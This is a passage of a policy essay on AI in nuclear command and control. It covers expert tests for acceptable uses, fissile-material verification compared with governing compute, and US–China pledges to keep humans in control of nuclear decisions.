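Depp, Scharre, Lin and Shanahan all accept some uses of AI, and Lin has the clearest test. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage when the AI fails. The case for a use is stronger when it meets more of these conditions.

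Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on this test. Software that flags possible problems with people who have access to nuclear weapons also does well, provided that a person reviews each case. Using AI to judge an attack warning does badly because an error could be catastrophic, there may be only minutes for review, and no country has data from a real nuclear missile attack with which to train or test the system.

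Depp and Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are more hopeful about early warning. They think AI could reduce the risk of a surprise attack and help a country's forces survive one and strike back. But they want the Pentagon to settle how people would use it. For example, they ask whether the Pentagon should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, a safeguard that would work only if the two made different mistakes. They also suggest that a system trained to spot missiles being fuelled might report "fueling" instead of "preparing to launch", because an analyst should be the one to draw the second conclusion. They want the United States to rule out any system like Perimeter.

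Shanahan is the most cautious. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery, which are mostly far from the decision to launch. He acknowledges that AI might improve early warning, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. At a minimum, he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

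All four agree with the board that a person must decide on nuclear use and that merely having a person present is not enough. They disagree with it mostly about how much to say in AI's favour. The board's warning is sound, but the phrase "too-heavy dependence" does not let an official tell an acceptable use from a dangerous one. Lin's conditions do, though cases between the two remain hard to judge.

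It is harder to establish how far governments have gone. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but mentioned work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Three months later, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warned that integration was under way without adequate safeguards. These accounts are compatible if the early uses are mainly supporting ones, such as cybersecurity. Using AI only to detect network intruders is much easier to justify under Lin's conditions than using it to advise a president whether missiles are coming.

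## Arms control methods and the governance of artificial intelligence

Governments that limit AI in their own nuclear forces will want to know whether their rivals do the same. Squassoni has worked for decades on similar problems involving nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them. She has made no known statement applying arms control methods to AI, though other experts have compared nuclear arms control with AI governance.

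### How Squassoni thinks arms control works

In *Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula*, Squassoni (2022) borrows a broad definition of "arms control" from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, for whom it meant "all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. This definition covers hotlines as well as treaties that cut arsenals, but it excludes sanctions, because a state imposes them without expecting its opponent to cooperate. Arms control requires two enemies to recognise a common interest, and each needs some reason to think the other will reciprocate.

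Squassoni ranked possible measures for Korea by how much they would steady a crisis or slow an arms race, how easy they would be to carry out, their scope, their urgency and whether they needed verification. She concluded that governments should begin with communication channels, advance notice of military activities and informal talks, because they would have to reduce the risks before eliminating them. She also warned that parties to a limited agreement may treat anything it does not forbid as permitted.

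In *Arms Control ‘Under Fire’* (2018), Squassoni credited treaties with providing transparency, predictability and stability. That year she also published an essay in *Foreign Policy*, "The Arms Control Believer", and the final report of the Fissile Zero Future project. A chapter she wrote with the physicist Malte Göttsche explains in detail how states could verify an agreement on fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed for bombs.

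*Fissile Material Stocks and Production* (Squassoni and Göttsche, 2021) considers limits on existing stocks and on the plants that make more, since a state with a working plant could replace what it gave up. The world had almost 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material in 2019, and a moderately sophisticated bomb may need only three or four kilograms of plutonium.

Under such an agreement, each state would declare its stocks. When the chapter came out, the United States and the United Kingdom were the only nuclear-armed states that had published figures for their military stocks. Even an honest declaration can be wrong. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records showed. In theory, that would be enough for hundreds of weapons, though the missing plutonium may never have existed.

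Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check states' declarations of nuclear material by weighing and measuring the material, watching it with cameras and testing sites for tiny traces of it. It is much easier to confirm that declared material is where it should be than to show that a state has no hidden stock. The agency tries to do both in most countries, but only the first in countries with nuclear weapons. South Africa had built only six or seven bombs and kept thousands of pages of records on its fissile material, but the agency took from the inspectors' arrival in 1993 until 2010 to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

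A well-chosen limit can make compliance easier to check. If a plant may produce only low-enriched uranium, which is impractical for a bomb, inspectors can look for particles of highly enriched uranium instead of accounting for every kilogram of uranium.

Squassoni and Göttsche want inspectors to detect a breach early enough for other states to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium stocks and centrifuges so that the country would need at least a year to produce a weapon. They do not specify what the response to a breach should be, and it often depends on politics. North Korea declared 90 grams of separated plutonium in the early 1990s, and measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency supported its suspicion that the figure was too low. The United States nevertheless made a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years and left the dispute over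 the declaration unresolved. Squassoni argued in 2022 that if governments treat North Korea only as a violator, they have to punish it to protect the rules, which makes a negotiated solution harder.

The chapter does not mention AI. In April 2024 Squassoni published a separate paper, *New Nuclear Energy: Assessing the National Security Risks*. Technology companies now want reactors to power AI data centres, but it is unclear whether she has addressed those plans.

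### Fissile material and computing power

States can check limits on fissile material partly because every nuclear weapon needs it. It is also the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to make, according to *A Step-by-step Approach to a Global Fissile Materials Cutoff*. Physics roughly determines how much is dangerous. NTI notes that the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium can also be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can compare what a state made with what it has left.

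The usual candidate for the same role in AI is compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which companies train and run their systems. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment finds that the comparison has "serious limitations". It is much harder to say how much compute makes a system dangerous, because the data, training methods and system design also matter. A limit that seems safe today could be too high after someone finds a more efficient way to train.

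Advanced chips meet some of the conditions. They are physical, expensive and countable, and the United States restricts their export. But people can use chips that are in another country, whereas a state cannot build a bomb with plutonium that stays abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

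A finished AI model is a computer file, so a company or a thief can copy it. Inspectors who had counted every chip in a country would not know how many copies of a model existed or where they were. They also couldn't tell from the chips alone whether a data centre had been used to train a weather model or a system for choosing military targets. They would need the operator's records, or monitoring equipment that kept its own records, and a way to check that nobody had tampered with either.

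Panda points to ownership as another difference. States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies develop, make and distribute much of the world's compute. Private ownership makes a treaty between governments harder to design, but it could help with enforcement at home, because a government can order a company to open its records, which it can't do to a rival's army.

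A secret AI breakthrough might also be harder to notice than a nuclear one. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, although analysts disagreed about what the traces meant. A new AI model may leave no such trace. Panda also doubts that governments could easily repeat the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

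Panda wrote his paper for a February 2026 meeting attended by more than 60 people. Participants doubted that governments could create an AI version of the nonproliferation system, and thought an IAEA-style model might not fit. They preferred smaller steps, and the Federation of American Scientists suggested red lines for the most dangerous uses, shared testing practices and confidence-building measures, including agreement on terminology. Squassoni's advice on Korea was similar. She wanted governments to start with what they could do before the larger agreement was possible.

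Squassoni and Göttsche advise nuclear-armed states to preserve old records, keep samples from dismantled plants and interview the people who ran them, long before any treaty requires it. This advice would carry over to AI quite well. AI companies could keep secure records of how they trained their largest models. Such records would be easy to keep now and very hard to reconstruct in twenty years. They would not reveal a model that somebody had trained in secret, a gap that inspectors also face with hidden plutonium.

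### What the United States and China have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree*). This one commitment took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by CNAS, the think tank where Depp and Scharre work.

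Still, the promise was easy to keep. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, as reported in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control "a good place to start". Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in another paper for the February 2026 meeting, described such agreements as important but "the lowest-hanging fruit".

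The quoted sentence does not define "human control". It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and advice that reach the person deciding, where AI could do much of its harm. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul had adopted a broader text calling for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). It may have objected to the text's breadth or had other reasons.

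Verifying that a person controls the launch of nuclear weapons would be very difficult. A missile launched on a machine's order looks the same from outside as one launched by a person. A state could show inspectors a command post where an officer has to turn a key, but it could not easily prove that it had no second, automatic system. Inspectors searching for hidden plutonium face a similar problem, but plutonium can leave particles for them to detect, and software does not. Inspectors would also have to examine some of the most secret equipment a state owns, and engineers could change the software after the inspection.

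An unverifiable promise can still have some value. Squassoni's list of past measures for managing crises includes the 1994 declaration in which the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could have retargeted the missiles within minutes. The declaration was more a political signal than a restraint, and the Biden–Xi statement is similar. Officials in both countries can cite it against anyone who proposes an automatic launch system, and other states can join it. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi extend it to other nuclear powers, and noted that France and the United Kingdom had already made similar statements.

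In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the two countries might move on to more detailed talks about the 2024 understanding. The agreement that emerged in November was broader but vaguer. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

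The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than being in control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Until they do, there is nothing definite to verify.

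It is unclear whether the United States and China agree on what to call the technology. Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The term could matter in a written agreement because a rule about superintelligence, read literally, would not cover a crude automatic system such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

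The two governments' less dramatic agreements of September 2026 may be more useful by Squassoni's criteria. The governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, and said their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If an AI agent from one country broke into a military network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. This would not require inspections, but the other side would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. The Chinese statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes, so it is too early to say whether the channel will work.

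### The board's call for talks with Russia

In January 2026, after Squassoni had left, the board called on the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for the use of AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control. This proposal is more specific than either understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. Guidelines could specify which tasks AI may perform, whereas a promise about the final decision does not cover the steps before it. The board asked for talks rather than a treaty with inspections, which was realistic because inspections would be hard.

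The September dialogue partly meets the request by giving two of the three countries a place to talk. But its stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI in general, and the published outcomes do not mention nuclear command. Wider agreements look unlikely for now. The United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. On the eve of Bessent's announcement, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

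Russia's absence is the larger gap. Long notes that the United States and China have both rejected leaving nuclear decisions to AI alone. He thinks handing over those decisions would appeal more to a leader who wants to be sure of retaliation but will not delegate authority or name a successor. The Soviet Union was in roughly that position when it built Perimeter. A promise between Washington and Beijing does not bind such a leader. In 2018 Squassoni wrote that the United States and Russia still had about 95 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and that other countries had little incentive to act until those two made progress. New START has since expired.
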